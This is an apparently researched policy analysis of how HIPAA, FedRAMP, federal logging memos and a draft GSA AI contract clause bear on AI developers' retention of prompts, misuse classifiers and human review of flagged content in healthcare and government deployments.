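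This permission belongs to the hospital. The developer can use it only if the BAA passes it on. Otherwise, the developer would have to ask the hospital to make the report. OpenAI's 2024 BAA permits processing that applicable law otherwise allows, which may be enough. The developer could often avoid the problem by leaving patients out of its report, because the suspect's login and questions about pathogens aren't PHI by themselves.

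The section does little to justify keeping the log in the first place. It applies when someone already has reason to believe a threat exists, and a developer storing a month of ordinary discharge letters has no such belief about any of them.

### The records that HIPAA requires

HIPAA also requires organisations to keep records, so it is a poor basis for a general objection to logging. The three relevant provisions apply to the developer as well as the hospital.

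Section 164.312(b) requires audit controls, mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic PHI. It doesn't specify what each log entry must include. A log of which employee opened which patient's file, and when, can satisfy the requirement without any text from the file. A developer with ZDR customers still needs audit controls on its machines, but it can have them without storing prompts.

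The second provision, 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D), requires organisations to review those records regularly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 164—Security and Privacy* (2021) lists audit logs, access reports and security incident reports as examples. The review is part of a duty to prevent, detect, contain and correct security violations, so its main targets are snooping employees and intruders. It could also expose a stolen access key if the hospital's account suddenly sent thousands of requests at night. A reviewer who saw only times and account names would probably miss a slow misuse campaign by a legitimate user.

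Section 164.316(b)(2) sets the six-year retention period that compliance advisers often quote. It covers written security policies and records of any action, activity or assessment that the Security Rule requires an organisation to document. Some organisations also keep audit logs for six years as evidence that they reviewed them, which is cautious but more than the plain wording requires. The section doesn't mention prompts or model outputs.

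Steinlin (2026), in *Is Claude HIPAA compliant?*, reads the rules more strictly, writing that customers need to log every prompt and response involving PHI and keep the logs for six years. His employer, Aptible, sells a gateway that does this logging. The three provisions don't plainly require such a log, though a hospital might well decide after a risk analysis that it wants one. If Steinlin were right, a hospital would need a copy of the material that ZDR customers don't want anyone to keep, although it could hold that copy itself.

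Anthropic retains records of activity and records of content for different periods. Its Compliance API, which lets customers inspect how their staff use Claude, has an activity feed that goes back six years. For organisations with HIPAA readiness enabled, the API keeps transcripts of some sessions on employees' computers for only 30 days.

The Security Rule gives organisations considerable choice in how they protect a log. They must analyse the risks to PHI and reduce them to a "reasonable and appropriate level", taking into account their size and technical capabilities, the cost of the measures, and the likelihood and seriousness of the risks. Some measures are mandatory, while others are "addressable", meaning an organisation can use an alternative if it documents why the standard measure would be unreasonable.

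HHS proposed to remove most of this flexibility in *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), published on 6 January. The proposal would make nearly all the measures mandatory and require encryption and multi-factor login with few exceptions. These changes could make a safety log more expensive to run, but they wouldn't prohibit one.

Final action on the proposed changes to the HIPAA Security Rule is now projected for July 2027. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) explains that the government's regulatory agenda had projected final action for May 2026, but the 2026 edition moved the date back 14 months and reclassified the rule as a "long-term action". Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that HHS received nearly 5,000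 comments on the proposal. The existing rule applies in the meantime.

### Anthropic's configurations

Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* lists which combinations of product and retention setting a hospital can use for PHI. It also lists which ones can reach Covered Models, Anthropic's name for Claude Fable 5 and other models for which it requires 30 days' retention as a safeguard against misuse. The name has nothing to do with HIPAA's covered entities. The main combinations, for a customer that has signed the BAA, are:

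| How the customer uses Claude | Retention | BAA applies | Covered Models available |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA-ready API | Standard | Yes | Yes |
| Regular API | ZDR | Yes | No |
| Regular API | Standard | No | Yes |
| Chat on a HIPAA-ready Enterprise plan | Standard | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code, the coding agent, on an Enterprise plan | ZDR | Yes | No |
| Claude Code on an employee's computer, with the HIPAA configuration | Standard | Yes | Yes |
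| Claude Code on an Enterprise plan, without the HIPAA configuration | Standard | No | Yes |

The three API rows suggest that HIPAA does not require ZDR. The HIPAA-ready API and the regular API with standard retention both keep a hospital's Fable 5 prompts for 30 days, but the BAA applies only to the first, so retention can't explain the difference. Anthropic attributes it to a wider set of safeguards, including encryption, access controls and audit logging. It tells customers with PHI that with HIPAA readiness "you do not also need ZDR".

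Anthropic's lists of eligible features confirm that storage doesn't determine eligibility, since tool search is ineligible under HIPAA readiness even though it stores nothing after a response. HIPAA readiness is also safer when a programmer makes a mistake. If the hospital's software tries to send a batch of queued requests, which Anthropic stores for 29 days, the HIPAA-ready API rejects it, while the regular API with ZDR accepts and stores it.

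HIPAA readiness and ZDR can't coexist in one API organisation, the unit to which Anthropic attaches a customer's account settings. A hospital needs two organisations if it wants to analyse patient notes with Fable 5 through the API and also wants its programmers to use Claude Code under ZDR with an API key. It must then make sure nobody sends PHI from an account the BAA doesn't cover. Once HIPAA readiness is on, an administrator can't switch it off.

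In 2024, Anthropic offered a BAA only for its API, and only to customers who qualified for zero data retention (ZDR). According to Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans*, agreements signed since 2 December 2025 can also cover Enterprise plans. Steinlin reports that agreements signed on or after 1 April 2026 can cover the API without ZDR. About ten weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and made data retention compulsory for it. Without the new option, API customers with PHI could not have used the model under a BAA.

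Claude Code customers had that problem for a time. IntuitionLabs' *Is Claude HIPAA compliant?* quotes earlier Anthropic text stating that no configuration gave BAA-covered access to Covered Models in Claude Code, and in mid-September Steinlin still described ZDR as the only way to bring Claude Code under the BAA. Anthropic has since changed its product and contract to add the HIPAA configuration shown in the table, without any amendment to HIPAA by HHS.

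The contracts also contain restrictions that HIPAA doesn't impose. Steinlin reports that Anthropic's implementation guide, which the BAA requires customers to follow, forbids using Claude Enterprise for diagnosis or treatment. He regards this as protection against lawsuits. The BAA's definition of PHI also excludes any data that a customer submits in breach of the guide. That exclusion may limit Anthropic's contractual obligations to the customer, but it doesn't change the legal definition of PHI.

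### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI requires API customers with a BAA to use one of four settings, which it groups under the name Modified Retention:

| Setting | Content kept to monitor misuse | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | None | No |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | None | No |
| Safety Retention | Whatever OpenAI's classifiers flag | Possible for flagged content |
| Eyes Off | Customer content in abuse-monitoring logs | Only if the law requires it |

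OpenAI has since renamed Eyes Off to "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing". With either of the last two settings, OpenAI lets customers process PHI through eligible parts of the API "even if data is retained". OpenAI employees may therefore read a flagged conversation about a patient even if the hospital has signed OpenAI's BAA.

OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* also lists uploaded files, batches and other features whose content OpenAI keeps until somebody deletes it. ChatGPT for Healthcare keeps conversations for the length of the contract unless the customer deletes them or chooses a shorter period. These periods are much longer than the 30-day retention that buyers object to in safety logs.

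OpenAI is still stricter than Anthropic in one way. Its BAA doesn't cover the default API setting, which has 30-day abuse-monitoring logs. But the guide states only that the BAA "currently requires" Modified Retention, and it lets OpenAI switch Modified Retention off if it is no longer required. That wording reads more like a company policy than a legal duty. For one feature, the API's web search, the BAA still requires a project with ZDR enabled and covers only an offline mode.

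Unless they have signed separate terms, customers with a BAA may use Modified Retention only for requests that involve PHI, and they need OpenAI's approval to extend it to anything else. A hospital that also uses the API to write software would have to accept normal logging for that traffic or negotiate with OpenAI. This limits the exemption from monitoring to the health data that justifies it, but the hospital has to separate its traffic.

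### How ZDR became the HIPAA setting

An early, undated version of OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum*, signed with a company called Chat Data, shows how HIPAA compliance came to be associated with zero data retention (ZDR). It allows the customer to send PHI only through a "HIPAA Workflow", a ZDR service "designed to avoid retention of any PHI". A start-up that asked OpenAI how to comply with HIPAA would have learned that it needed ZDR, which was true for OpenAI's API.

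The same arrangement suited the supplier, because a developer that stores PHI has to control access to it, include it in its risk analysis and return or destroy it when the contract ends. If the PHI leaks, the developer must tell the hospital, which must notify the affected patients within 60 days of discovering the breach. HHS also publishes a list of breaches affecting 500 or more people. A company whose API was built mainly for other industries could avoid much of this work by not storing the data. Encryption could also avoid some of it, because the notification duties don't apply to properly encrypted PHI if the thief lacks the key.

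OpenAI never applied the principle consistently. The 2024 addendum required ZDR for the API but also covered ChatGPT Enterprise, which stored customers' conversations. By January 2026, OpenAI also accepted Modified Abuse Monitoring in place of ZDR for the API (*HIPAA-Eligible Endpoints*, 2026).

Buyers' language has changed more slowly. In *BAA for Azure Foundry models*, a March 2026 post on a Microsoft forum, Tran (2026) asked how to sign a BAA for a "HIPAA compliant version" of several models with ZDR, "given that we operate in the health tech space". This is one person's request, but it treats the BAA and ZDR as a package. The older assumption also remains in Anthropic's software. When a HIPAA-ready customer requests an ineligible feature, the API returns an error message describing it as unavailable to HIPAA-regulated organisations "without Zero Data Retention". Anthropic's documentation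 explains that the customer should remove the feature regardless of that phrase.

Some health organisations have a binding reason to refuse a safety log. Their existing business associate agreements (BAAs) with hospitals or insurers may forbid it, and HIPAA leaves stricter state privacy laws in force. Separate federal rules also protect records of treatment for drug and alcohol addiction. A reviewer who gives one of these reasons, rather than saying only that HIPAA requires zero data retention (ZDR), can point to a specific clause or statute. The developer can then check whether it forbids storage, human reading or only disclosure to somebody else.

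Signing a new BAA has become easier. Eligible OpenAI and Anthropic customers can accept a standard agreement in their account settings, and OpenAI's API customers don't need an enterprise contract to get one. Customers can't edit Anthropic's standard agreement, so a small clinic that accepts it also accepts Anthropic's retention terms. A large hospital system can still ask for a negotiated BAA, including one with stricter retention limits than HIPAA's.

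## FedRAMP and the boundary around federal systems

When a US federal agency buys access to an AI model, it relies on an outside security assessment as well as the supplier's contract. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) runs these assessments for the whole government, so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the entire process. An assessment covers a defined set of systems, people and data flows. A developer that logs an agency's prompts to look for misuse must either include the log in that set or explain why federal data is handled outside it. These rules don't forbid safety monitoring, but they can make it slower to set up.

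### How a service becomes certified

Suppose a benefits agency wants a model to summarise disability claims. It looks for a service in the FedRAMP Marketplace, the programme's public list, and reads the supplier's security documents. Its own officials then decide whether to accept the risk of using the service for this purpose. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people believed that a "FedRAMP authorization" meant this decision had already been made for every agency. The programme therefore now uses "FedRAMP Certification" instead, and it changed the Marketplace labels on 4 May 2026.

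FedRAMP also replaced its impact levels that day. Agencies rate their own systems Low, Moderate or High, depending on how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. FedRAMP used the same three words for cloud services, which invited confusion between the agency's rating and the supplier's. It now sorts services into four classes, which GovDataHosting's *FedRAMP 20x and New Certification Classes* matches to the old levels:

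| Class | Former level | Automated checks per security indicator (20x route) | History of results (20x route) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Optional | Optional |
| B | Low | At least 1, recommended | Recommended |
| C | Moderate | At least 2 | 6 months |
| D | High | At least 4 | 18 months |

The last two columns apply to 20x, the newer of two routes to certification. The older route, Rev5, relies mainly on documented plans and is named after the fifth revision of SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under 20x, suppliers instead show measured results, such as those from repeated automated tests of their systems' configuration. On either route, suppliers seeking Class B, C or D need a recent assessment by an independent assessor that FedRAMP recognises. Under the certification rules that FedRAMP (2026) published in June,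 a supplier can also seek Class A with a SOC 2 Type II report from the past year and some extra evidence. Suppliers set their own retention periods under SOC 2, so an agency can learn little from a Class A certificate about how long a supplier keeps prompts.

After more than a year of pilots, FedRAMP opened 20x to suppliers generally in June 2026 (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026). It will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027 and keep existing ones active until at least the end of 2028. FedRAMP's changelog (2026) records the first full 20x Class C certification on 2 November. Class D was still at an earlier stage; FedRAMP published proposed pilot requirements for it in October.

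The Consolidated Rules for 2026 govern both routes. They took effect on 4 July, but most existing certificate holders have until 1 January 2027 to start following them, and some have longer. A service with an older certificate may therefore still follow the previous rules on boundaries and changes.

After certification, the supplier reports regularly to its agency customers and undergoes an independent assessment each year. FedRAMP used to call this "continuous monitoring" and now mostly calls it "ongoing certification". Both terms mean checking that the service remains secure, not watching for misuse of the model.

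The incident-reporting rules have a similar focus. FedRAMP's definition of an incident includes violations of acceptable use policies, so it could arguably cover an agency employee asking the model to write malware. But suppliers must report only incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that the previous rules also covered a merely "potential" loss. Under the current rules, malware aimed at somebody outside the government would probably not trigger a report.

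### What belongs inside the boundary

Suppliers and assessors have long called the assessed set of systems the authorization boundary. The new rules define it in FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), which requires a supplier to include every information resource likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud services, adds that "nothing else has to be in your boundary". The supplier sets the boundary itself and documents it for FedRAMP and the agencies.

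How the line applies to misuse monitoring depends on how FedRAMP (2026) defines these terms. "Federal customer data" means whatever an agency or its users upload, store or otherwise supply to the service. It excludes account information, telemetry and similar metadata that the supplier generates. "Handle" includes reading, reviewing, storing and transmitting data. "Information resources" include personnel as well as computers and software.

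The benefits agency's prompts are clearly federal customer data. It is less clear whether the model's answers are, because the agency doesn't supply them and they aren't metadata either. However, a summary of a disability claim repeats much of what the agency sent, so a cautious supplier would treat prompts and answers the same way.

### Following a prompt through the monitoring

If a real-time classifier reads a claim file that an agency employee sends to the model, the computers that run the classifier belong inside the assessed scope because they handle federal customer data. If the developer then saves the prompt and answer for 30 days, the storage belongs there too. Both conclusions follow from the definitions, although FedRAMP's rules don't mention misuse classifiers or safety logs by name.

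The classifier's scores look more like service metadata, because the supplier generates them. The scope rules require the supplier to include metadata only if the system holding it is likely to handle federal customer data or affect its security. So a developer could probably send such scores to a monitoring system outside the boundary. Embeddings are harder to justify as metadata because they can reveal the original text. FedRAMP also warns that an agency's contract may require the supplier to protect more than the definition covers, or may give the agency ownership of usage data.

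A person may need to read a prompt that looks dangerous. FedRAMP's rules don't limit this work to a particular group of employees, but anyone who opens a flagged prompt is handling federal customer data, so the supplier's assessment must cover them. A boundary that included the log but left out the trust-and-safety staff who read it would be hard to defend. The scope rules don't restrict reviewers' citizenship or location, but an agency can do so in its contract.

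The supplier may also use a system that its own assessment doesn't fully cover, such as another company's tool for searching logs. It must document how it uses that system, why it needs it, and how it limits the risk to federal data. Since November, Marketplace pages have listed these third-party resources and shown which have FedRAMP certification. An agency can therefore find out about an uncertified tool before sending any prompts that would reach it, and decide not to use the service.

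This matters when the host and the developer are different companies. If the host of a certified government service had to pass prompts to the developer, as AWS initially did for Claude Fable 5, the developer's log would presumably count as a third-party resource. A host that kept the log and did the monitoring itself could include everything in its own assessment.

A developer looking for one attacker across many accounts would ideally search its federal and commercial customers' prompts together. But if it copies the benefits agency's prompts into its commercial log, that log then holds federal customer data and falls within FedRAMP's scope. The developer could have the whole log assessed, which might be expensive, or it could analyse federal prompts separately inside the boundary and export only the resulting scores.

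The second option is easier to get through an assessment, but the developer might not be able to use scores alone to connect an agency account to the commercial accounts used in the same campaign. Moving information into the boundary is safer, because the developer can add an attack pattern learned from commercial customers to the monitor there without exposing federal data.

### When a new monitor needs notice

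FedRAMP treats a change as significant if it is likely to "substantively affect the security or privacy posture" of a system. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) divides these changes into types with different notice periods. Its examples include AI services but not misuse monitoring. FedRAMP itself lists adding a model, but the other classifications below are inferences from the nearest example.

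| Change | Nearest FedRAMP example | Likely type | Notice to agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching an existing monitor to recognise a new attack | Updating security signatures | Routine | None |
| Replacing a monitoring tool with a similar one | Swapping one scanning tool for another | Adaptive | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| Adding a model to a certified AI service, with no new service receiving the data | The same | Adaptive | Within 10 business days after finishing |
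| Sending flagged prompts to a new outside company | Adding an AI capability that uses a new third-party service | Transformative | 30 and 10 business days before starting, and after finishing |
| Training a classifier on an agency's prompts | Training on federal customer data | Transformative | 30 and 10 business days before starting, and after finishing |

A new monitor that reads an existing log inside the boundary would probably be an adaptive change. But if a service starts keeping prompts for 30 days instead of deleting them immediately, a break-in could expose a month of disability claims. FedRAMP describes a change as transformative if it alters the service's risk profile, and the new log arguably does, even if no other company receives the data.

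The same reasoning applies to a new model with its own retention requirement, such as Anthropic's Covered Models. Adding a model is normally an adaptive change, but this assumes the model doesn't expose federal data to new services. If the model's terms require the host to send prompts to the developer, the supplier should expect to treat the change as transformative.

A supplier must give about six weeks' notice of a transformative change but doesn't normally need FedRAMP's approval. FedRAMP can require its approval or a longer delay as part of a corrective action plan or another agreement. A change that moves the whole service into a different class also requires a new assessment.

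During an emergency or incident, a supplier can make any significant change immediately and send the notices and complete the assessment afterwards. A developer that found an attacker using an agency's account could probably rely on this to start saving that account's prompts at once. It would have a weaker case if it decided that its newest model was capable enough to need more monitoring, because it would know that before release and have time to give notice.

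### What the audit controls record

NIST's catalogue requires certified services to keep logs, but for a different purpose from misuse monitoring. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* includes five relevant controls in the Rev5 baselines for Classes B, C and D.

Control AU-2 requires the supplier to choose which types of event to log and explain why they would be enough to investigate an incident. AU-12 requires the system to produce those records, and FedRAMP extends this to every component that can do so. Under AU-3, each record must show what happened, when and where, what caused it, how it ended, and who or what was involved. The supplier must review the records for inappropriate or unusual activity (AU-6) and keep them long enough to support investigations and meet other retention rules (AU-11).

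For the benefits agency, one record might show that a named employee sent a request to the model at 10:14 from a certain network address, and that the request succeeded. This would satisfy AU-3 without including any text from the disability claim. The supplier can choose to log more, and for Classes C and D a further control calls for it to specify any additional information its records will contain. That could include prompts and answers, but FedRAMP doesn't require them.

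One control in NIST's catalogue, AU-14 on session audits, covers recording or viewing what a user does during a session. It requires organisations to consult lawyers when they develop and use this capability. FedRAMP doesn't include AU-14 in any baseline. NIST's controls neither require developers to store prompts nor forbid them from doing so.

The 20x route has similar requirements in less detail. FedRAMP's *Monitoring, Logging, and Auditing* (2026) requires suppliers to maintain a list of the events they log, collect the records in a central system that resists tampering, and keep reviewing them. Limiting staff access to logs to when they need it is optional, but an agency may want to request it separately because it would be an important protection for a log full of prompts.

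A supplier could include model misuse in its definition of "inappropriate or unusual activity" under AU-6, giving its assessor a reason to check whether anyone reviews the records for misuse. But FedRAMP classifies AU-6 reviews as vulnerability detection, which suggests that it mainly expects them to find weaknesses in the service. A supplier can pass the assessment by looking only for intruders and suspicious logins.

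FedRAMP used to be more specific about how long suppliers should keep these records. An earlier version of AU-11, reproduced in Cloudaware's *AU-11 Audit Record Retention*, required suppliers to keep them online for at least 90 days and to store them offline for a further period. It also referred suppliers to M-21-31, the federal logging memo. The current version lets the supplier set the retention period. FedRAMP has removed most such values from its baselines and encourages suppliers to compete on quality instead of meeting a common minimum.

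### The federal logging memo and its replacement

In 2021, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies run their computer systems, issued M-21-31, a memo that set long retention periods for logs. Cloud.gov, a government-run hosting platform, keeps logs in active storage for 12 months and in cheaper "cold" storage for another 18, according to its *Logging requirements*. Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) reports that agencies had to keep recordings of raw network traffic for only 72 hours, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described as a compromise between their value to investigators and the cost of storage.

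The Government Accountability Office found that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the deadline for the memo's advanced level, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). OMB withdrew M-21-31 on 22 May 2026, so its 30-month retention rule no longer applies. In the replacement, M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, Vought (2026) wrote that keeping vast quantities of data "without clear utility" had proved impractical for most agencies.

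The new minimum is six months of immediately searchable logs and a year of retrievable ones. However, the memo's scoring system is looser, because agencies must reach only its "Advanced" level, which requires three months of searchable logs. The six-month figure appears at the higher "Optimal" level. The deadlines run from 20 August 2026, when CISA published its detailed guidance, the Logging Reference Architecture. Agencies had to submit their plans by 18 November and have until early July 2027 to reach the Advanced level.

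M-26-14 covers systems that agencies run and systems that others run on their behalf. The logs must let an agency's security staff identify users, trace network connections, see what data somebody opened, changed or destroyed, and look for unusual behaviour. If the agency suspects a break-in, it must share relevant logs with CISA and the FBI on request, as far as the law allows. The memo gives AI developers no right to see the logs.

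M-26-14 calls for CISA guidance on preventing logs from capturing data unlawfully and on protecting sensitive information in them, but it doesn't mention prompts or model outputs. CISA's detailed architecture may cover them. Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, a blog post for the federal IT supplier Swish, reports that the architecture directs agencies to log user prompts, system prompts, model outputs and the actions of AI agents.

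If agencies apply M-26-14's minimum to those logs, the benefits agency would have to keep its employees' conversations with the model for a year, about twelve times as long as the 30-day safety log that many commercial buyers resist. The agency could still ask the developer for zero data retention, since it must make the records available to its own security staff but need not leave a copy with the developer. But it would struggle to argue that federal policy treats any stored prompt as an unacceptable risk.

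The agency needs some way to collect the records. For ordinary event logs, suppliers could comply with FedRAMP's earlier rules by letting agencies export the logs, according to myctrl.tools' *AU-11 Audit Record Retention*. If an AI supplier lets agencies export only login records, an agency might have to record prompts in its own software before sending them to the model.

### The fast track for AI services

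In August 2025, the government's Chief Information Officers Council asked FedRAMP to speed up its work on AI services for federal employees. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, announced that services on the fast track would have to meet the 20x requirements within two months. The criteria FedRAMP (2025) published on 18 August apply to conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely. A service also needs enterprise features such as single sign-on and access controls, a place on GSA's main purchasing schedule, and either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council.

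The remaining criterion is to "guarantee data separation and protection". FedRAMP explains that this means "model information from training on customer data" must not leave the customer's environment without the customer's permission. This addresses the worry that a model might learn something from one agency's files and reveal it elsewhere. The explanation doesn't mention storing prompts, reviewing them or checking them for misuse. A developer could therefore keep a 30-day safety log and still satisfy this wording, as long as it didn't train on the log. To train a misuse classifier on agency prompts and use it for other customers, the developer would probably need each agency's permission.

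ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list. OpenAI planned to obtain a 20x Low authorization by early November 2025, but a government shutdown interrupted FedRAMP's work that autumn. In December, FedRAMP (2025) reported that three AI services had met the criteria and that it expected to authorize all of them at the Low level in January. It planned to do the independent assessments itself, for the first time.

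OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API had reached the 20x Moderate level, which FedRAMP renamed Class C a week later. FedRAMP didn't grant its first full 20x Class C certification until November, so OpenAI's April authorization was part of the pilot. FedRAMP has distinguished pilot certifications from full ones in its Marketplace since October.

The announcement describes a separate FedRAMP environment in which agencies could use GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI plans to add features through significant change notifications and to narrow the gap with its commercial products. Because of that gap, an agency can't assume the commercial terms on retention and abuse monitoring apply unchanged. The announcement doesn't mention either subject, but it refers agencies to a package that sets out the assessment's scope, the supported features and each side's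 responsibilities.

The benefits agency could use that package to check whether the environment stores prompts for abuse monitoring, and whether OpenAI employees can read them. If the documents describe only security logs, the agency would have to ask OpenAI directly. The same questions apply to any developer's government service. An agency can't tell from certification alone whether the service includes models with compulsory retention, such as Anthropic's Covered Models, or whether the developer or the host monitors them.

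Classified networks raise the same questions under different rules. M-26-14 excludes national security systems and certain defence and intelligence systems, so its logging minimums don't apply there. If a network has no outside connection, the developer can't receive prompts, or even classifier scores, unless the agency lets someone take them off the network. The agency or the host would have to run the monitoring on the network itself, and any developer staff who reviewed flagged prompts would need the appropriate security clearances.

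## Contract clauses on US government data

An agency's contract for a FedRAMP-certified AI service can restrict what the supplier does with the agency's prompts more tightly than FedRAMP does. In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) drafted a standard clause to do this, 552.239-7001, for the government-wide contracts it manages. Under either of the clause's two drafts, a developer could probably run real-time classifiers on an agency's prompts. However, it would have no clear right to store the prompts to look for misuse, and its staff could seldom read what the classifiers flagged. An agency could choose to permit more.

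### The two drafts

GSA released the first draft on 6 March and a revised draft on 17 June, after what Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes as "substantial pushback from industry". GSA's official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), invited comments until 3 August. It left open whether GSA would then proceed by formal rulemaking or by a deviation, which lets an agency use a clause that its regulations don't yet contain. GSA doesn't appear to have finalized the clause.

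The clause falls under a broader policy, M-25-22, the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) April 2025 memo on how agencies should buy AI. The memo tells agencies to bar suppliers from training commercially available models on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. It also calls for clear requirements that make it easy for suppliers to offer their best products. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group, argues in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the clause's vague scope defeats that aim. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, adds that M-25-22 exempts a wider range of common commercial products than GSA would.

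Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, compare the two drafts in detail. The differences that matter most for monitoring are:

| Subject | 6 March draft | 17 June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | All AI systems | Large language models (LLMs) that process government data, except in common commercial products or for incidental uses |
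| Government's licence to use the system | "any lawful Government purpose" | Only the purposes and work described in the contract |
| Ban on training with government data | LLMs and "other machine learning or AI models" | LLMs |
| Access by suppliers' staff | Only if strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents | Technical controls must prevent it "during normal operations" |
| Incidents to report within 72 hours | "confirmed or suspected" | Any that affect a company handling government data |
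| Companies that didn't sign the contract | The contractor is responsible for their compliance | The contractor must pass duties on to them or obtain their attestation |

### Who owns a classifier's score

Under both drafts, the government would own "Government Data", which covers what an agency submits to the model and what the model produces. The benefits agency would own both its prompts and the summaries of its disability claims. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), also includes metadata, logs and "derivative data" in the outputs, except for technical data without "government usage context", such as token counts and processing times.

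Under the clause, a classifier's score probably belongs to the government because it reveals something about how the agency used the model. FedRAMP defines customer data more narrowly, so a developer might be allowed to send such scores elsewhere under FedRAMP but not under the clause.

The June draft makes this reading more likely because its definition of an LLM system, as quoted by the Business Software Alliance, includes "guardrails" and "monitoring systems". A classifier's results could therefore count as output of the system itself. In April, TechNet, another technology trade group, warned in *Comments on Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026) that the government might end up owning telemetry and audit records that suppliers need for security.

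### Storing prompts to look for misuse

Government ownership of data wouldn't by itself prevent a developer from keeping a log. The March draft licenses suppliers to "copy, store, transmit, modify, display, and use" government data while the contract lasts, but only to perform the contract or to provide the technical support and maintenance it requires. Any other use needs written authorisation from the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract.

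A real-time classifier fits the first purpose fairly easily if it is part of the service the agency bought. A 30-day safety log is harder to justify. The developer could argue that it can't perform the contract safely without looking for stolen accounts, and the draft requires "continuous monitoring" to protect government data from unauthorised access. That might justify a log used to catch intruders, but it would be a weak justification for searching disability claims for signs that an authorised user is planning to attack someone else.

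The June draft seems no more permissive. According to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, suppliers could store or process government data only when reasonably necessary to perform the contract. The Business Software Alliance points out that the permitted uses don't expressly include security. It asks GSA to let suppliers use government prompts and outputs for security and "abuse prevention", but also for developing and improving their products. The government has much more reason to refuse product development, so combining the two weakens the case for monitoring.

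Both drafts also require suppliers to keep government data logically separate from other customers' data. A developer therefore couldn't log the benefits agency's prompts together with commercial customers' prompts, though it could perhaps search the two sets separately.

The training ban is also a problem for a developer that wants to use the agency's prompts to improve a misuse classifier. GSA's March wording prohibited this fairly clearly because it covered other AI models as well as LLMs. The June wording mentions only LLMs, but it may still cover a classifier if monitoring systems count as part of the LLM.

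GSA expects suppliers to keep improving how they detect illegal or prohibited content, including by regularly evaluating the system's outputs. But both drafts exclude the government's own outputs from that evaluation, so a developer couldn't use this duty to justify examining the summaries its system produces for the benefits agency.

A willing agency could remove most of these obstacles. Under the March draft, the contracting officer can authorise further uses in writing, and the agency and contractor can agree to revise the data rules for a particular order. The June draft also lets the contracting officer expressly authorise exceptions to its handling rules. A developer would have to raise misuse monitoring before the agency places its order, and the agency would have to see enough benefit to agree.

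### Blocking requests and suspending users

Even a classifier that stores nothing could violate the contract by blocking a request. Under both drafts, the system must not refuse to produce an output because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". GSA can't use this rule to require a developer to retrain its model, but a developer can usually adjust a separate classifier without retraining. If the classifier enforces the developer's own usage policy, blocking the agency's request would seem to break the rule. The developer would have a better defence if the law prohibited the requested output.

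The March licence for "any lawful Government purpose" would have left the developer with even less to enforce. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) gives the example of an agency that builds psychological profiles of disability applicants to find those most likely to abandon an appeal. The nonprofit considers this lawful but potentially contrary to major developers' usage policies. If a developer's monitoring had revealed such a project, the developer would have struggled to object under the March licence.

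By June, GSA had limited the licence to the purposes and work described in the contract. An agency that bought a model to summarise claims, for example, could no longer rely on the licence to write malware with it. But GSA kept the rule on refusals and still describes the licence as "irrevocable". The Business Software Alliance worries that this word could prevent a supplier from suspending a customer that misuses the system. Monitoring would then be less useful, because the developer couldn't act on misuse it detected.

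### Reading flagged prompts

GSA's March draft would require "eyes off" handling of government data, allowing human review only when strictly necessary to provide the system or "respond to incidents". The supplier would have to log and justify each access and let the government see the record.

The exception for incidents might cover some misuse. GSA's reporting rule uses the definition of an incident in federal information security law, which, like FedRAMP's, includes violations of acceptable use policies. If the same definition applies to the "eyes off" rule, a reviewer could open an employee's request for malware as part of responding to an incident. But the developer would then have to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours, even if it only suspected an incident, and send daily updates until it resolved the matter. Since most alarms can turn out to be false, a developer that treated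 every one as a suspected incident would send the government many unnecessary notices.

The June draft replaces these exceptions with technical controls. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement quotes several of them, including processing "without human content review", access controls that stop staff from viewing government data, and audit logs that don't capture it. Letson and colleagues also list encryption that makes the data unreadable to people.

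A developer could argue that investigating a flagged prompt isn't part of "normal operations", but this would be hard to maintain if its reviewers did it every day. Even if the argument held, encryption could leave the reviewers with nothing they could read. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA to settle whether the clause prohibits human review for "safety, abuse moderation, or quality assurance". It also asked for an exception letting contractors' project staff read the model's answers, which they need to do their work.

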